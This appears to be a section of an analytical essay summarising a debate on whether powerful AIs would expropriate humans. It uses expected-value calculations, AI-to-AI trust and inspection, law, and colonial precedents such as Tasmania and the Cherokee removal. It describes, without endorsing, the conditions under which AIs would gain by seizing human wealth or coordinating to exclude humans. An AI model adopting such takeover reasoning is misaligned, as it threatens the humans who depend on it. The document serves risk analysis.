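Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Let r be the extra chance that an AI later loses everything because the seizure made such seizures normal. On average, the AI would end up with (1 − r)/(1 − h) times its original wealth, so it would do better to leave humans alone if r is greater than h.

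If humans own 10 percent of everything, an added risk of more than 10 percent is enough to protect them. If they own 1 percent, just over 1 percent is enough. A smaller human share of property strengthens this protection because there is less to steal, whereas a smaller share of power weakens most of the other protections. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, which would help humans in this respect.

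The calculation ignores delay, and an AI that expected to become obsolete in a century might not care much about losing its property then. It also assumes that the AI can become obsolete. Filan suggested that progress might eventually end with a best possible AI. Assadi replied that fashions and ways of organising an economy would keep changing, so even an AI with perfect engineering skills could stop being in demand. Assadi also raised the objection that upgrades might keep AIs from ever becoming obsolete, and asked why they couldn't do the same for humans. Filan thought a mind designed to be upgraded would be easier to upgrade.

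#### If the strongest AIs have nothing to fear

Filan then imagined AIs that could never become obsolete and did 60 percent of the work, while weaker AIs did the other 40 percent and humans did none. The strong AIs would not fear being robbed later, but the weaker ones would. Assadi answered that if the strong AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages, and the extra labour cost could exceed the value of what the strong AIs took.

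The strong AIs might respond by getting rid of the weaker ones too. Filan observed that they could take over their rivals' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi thought that threatened AIs might destroy their own computers first. He also argued that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to replace the ones they had got rid of.

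With the threat of a strike, the argument depends less on every AI expecting the same fate. But the weaker AIs must still see the seizure of human property as a warning that their own could be seized too. If the strong AIs could convince them that only humans were at risk, there would be no strike.

### Where the AIs would draw the line

Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could easily distinguish between taking property from humans and taking it from each other. They compare an AI that takes human property to a farmer who takes eggs from a hen. Nobody who sees this concludes that the farmer will rob his neighbours. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who would be too weak to defend it.

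Assadi asks why the division should be between AIs and humans. Most ways of dividing the world into two groups never lead to war. Future alliances might each contain both AIs and humans, or several groups of AIs might oppose one another. The finding that models favoured résumés they had written themselves gives some support to the second possibility, because such a preference could divide AIs from one another.

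Kokotajlo considers the division between AIs and humans a natural Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. Assadi agrees that it could become one if humans denied AIs rights, because the AIs would then share a grievance. This is one of his reasons for giving them rights. Doing so might remove the grievance, but AIs and humans would still be visibly different.

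Filan raised the case of pigs, which humans kill without worrying that a stronger species will copy the example. Assadi answered that pigs do not respect a general rule against killing, so humans are not breaking a shared agreement when they eat them. He added that few people have considered that powerful AIs might come later, while AIs will know to expect successors. He conceded that the argument gave him a reason to reconsider vegetarianism. Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians, even though they have thought about powerful future AIs more than almost anyone.

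#### Checking what another AI intends

The disagreement is about whether an AI that robs humans can reassure the other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI to represent their interests. Humans could not take part on equal terms, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

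Suppose humans own 10 percent of all wealth, and robbing them would normally add 20 percentage points to each AI's risk of later losing everything. The AIs would then leave humans alone. If inspection cut that added risk to 5 points, they would do better to take the property. The AIs need only enough trust in one another to bring the added risk below the human share of wealth.

The same ability would remove the protection that humans get from standing between two blocs. If the bloc of 5 could prove that it would never expel the bloc of 4.9, the two could safely remove humans at any threshold below about 98 percent. Better cooperation between AIs therefore weakens two of the main arguments for including humans.

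Assadi doubts that AIs will be so transparent. Neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. Rivals would also have reasons to conceal their strengths. He is probably right that some distrust would remain. But humans need the AIs to distrust each other enough to make a seizure risky while still cooperating enough to avoid a war that destroys everything humans own.

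#### One law for AIs and humans

In his 2009 essay *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live well on what they owned if AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves. He compared a future run by machines to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their savings.

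The difficulty is keeping humans and AIs under the same law. A legal system can protect some people's property well while denying rights to others, as American law did under slavery. Hanson's argument is stronger if excluding humans would damage the rest of the system. An AI that had lent money to a human business, for example, could lose its loan if other AIs seized the business. But the AIs might protect themselves by agreeing to honour all debts to AIs and cancel only human claims.

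Assadi gives the example of Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's contracts or software, but the company does not take his cart. Assadi thinks humans could likewise keep the simple property rights they understand while AIs used more complicated ones, provided both had started in the same legal system. But the seller also has a vote, and the police and courts would take his side against Amazon. In the AI scenario, the stronger parties would control the courts as well.

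Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. They predict that the city's human residents would soon hold nearly all the power anyway. The comparison favours their argument because mice, unlike humans, cannot go to court or understand a contract. But it does show why a law cannot protect the weak indefinitely if nobody with power wants to enforce it.

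### Rivals who divided other people's land

European colonial powers were rivals of roughly similar strength and often fought one another, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and the Americas among themselves. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo quotes his own comment from three years earlier, in which he imagines a Native American who expects to benefit from the laws and balance of power that kept the peace in Europe. That person would have been badly mistaken. Several AIs could likewise compete fiercely and still agree to leave humans out.

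The comparison is a serious problem for the idea that a balance of power protects outsiders, because colonial governments did not generally conclude that taking land overseas would endanger their own property at home. However, Kokotajlo says in an earlier essay on the conquests, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), that he is not a historian and has not studied the cases in detail.

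Assadi disputes how much the conquerors took. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Conquerors found it easier to govern through existing leaders than to replace everyone. This is evidence against total expropriation, but it should not reassure most people much, because the local rulers survived by helping to control a population, which AIs might not need them to do. Filan also pointed out that conquest often led to slavery or large losses of land.

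Assadi accepts Tasmania as a case of near-total destruction. British settlers killed much of the indigenous population in the early nineteenth century and removed most of the survivors to a penal settlement. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and to the lack of any shared legal system or Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He thinks humans could avoid both dangers if AIs joined the human economy while the technology gap was still small.

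Kokotajlo tested that hope with a story about an invented island, Atlantis. European traders arrive in 1500 and cannot land without the islanders' permission. The islanders hire more and more of them, but the islanders' religion forbids learning how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run the economy. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would lose control long before then, even though the Europeans started as their employees and servants. A sceptic in the same discussion accepts that AIs may become powerful but doubts that they would naturally unite against humans, who built them and gave each a place in human society. Kokotajlo chose the story's ending, so it cannot prove him right, but it does illustrate a problem that gradual integration leaves unsolved, which is that the weaker side keeps falling further behind.

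The Cherokees came closer to the situation that Assadi recommends. They had treaties with the United States, took up modern farming and adopted a similar system of government. The government removed them from their land anyway in the 1830s. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake, because other tribes became less willing to trust American promises. But the prospect of losing that trust did not stop President Andrew Jackson, and white landowners had little reason to fear that he would remove them next.

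Filan also took the case as a warning that property rights may be hard to restore once someone has broken them. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of starting to seize property. If the AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10 percent with 20 AIs and 63 percent with 200. Assadi agreed that one seizure could set off a chain reaction, but suggested that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the whole system. Having more blocs would thus give humans more possible attackers as well as more possible protectors, and the protectors would have to care enough about the precedent to fight another AI.
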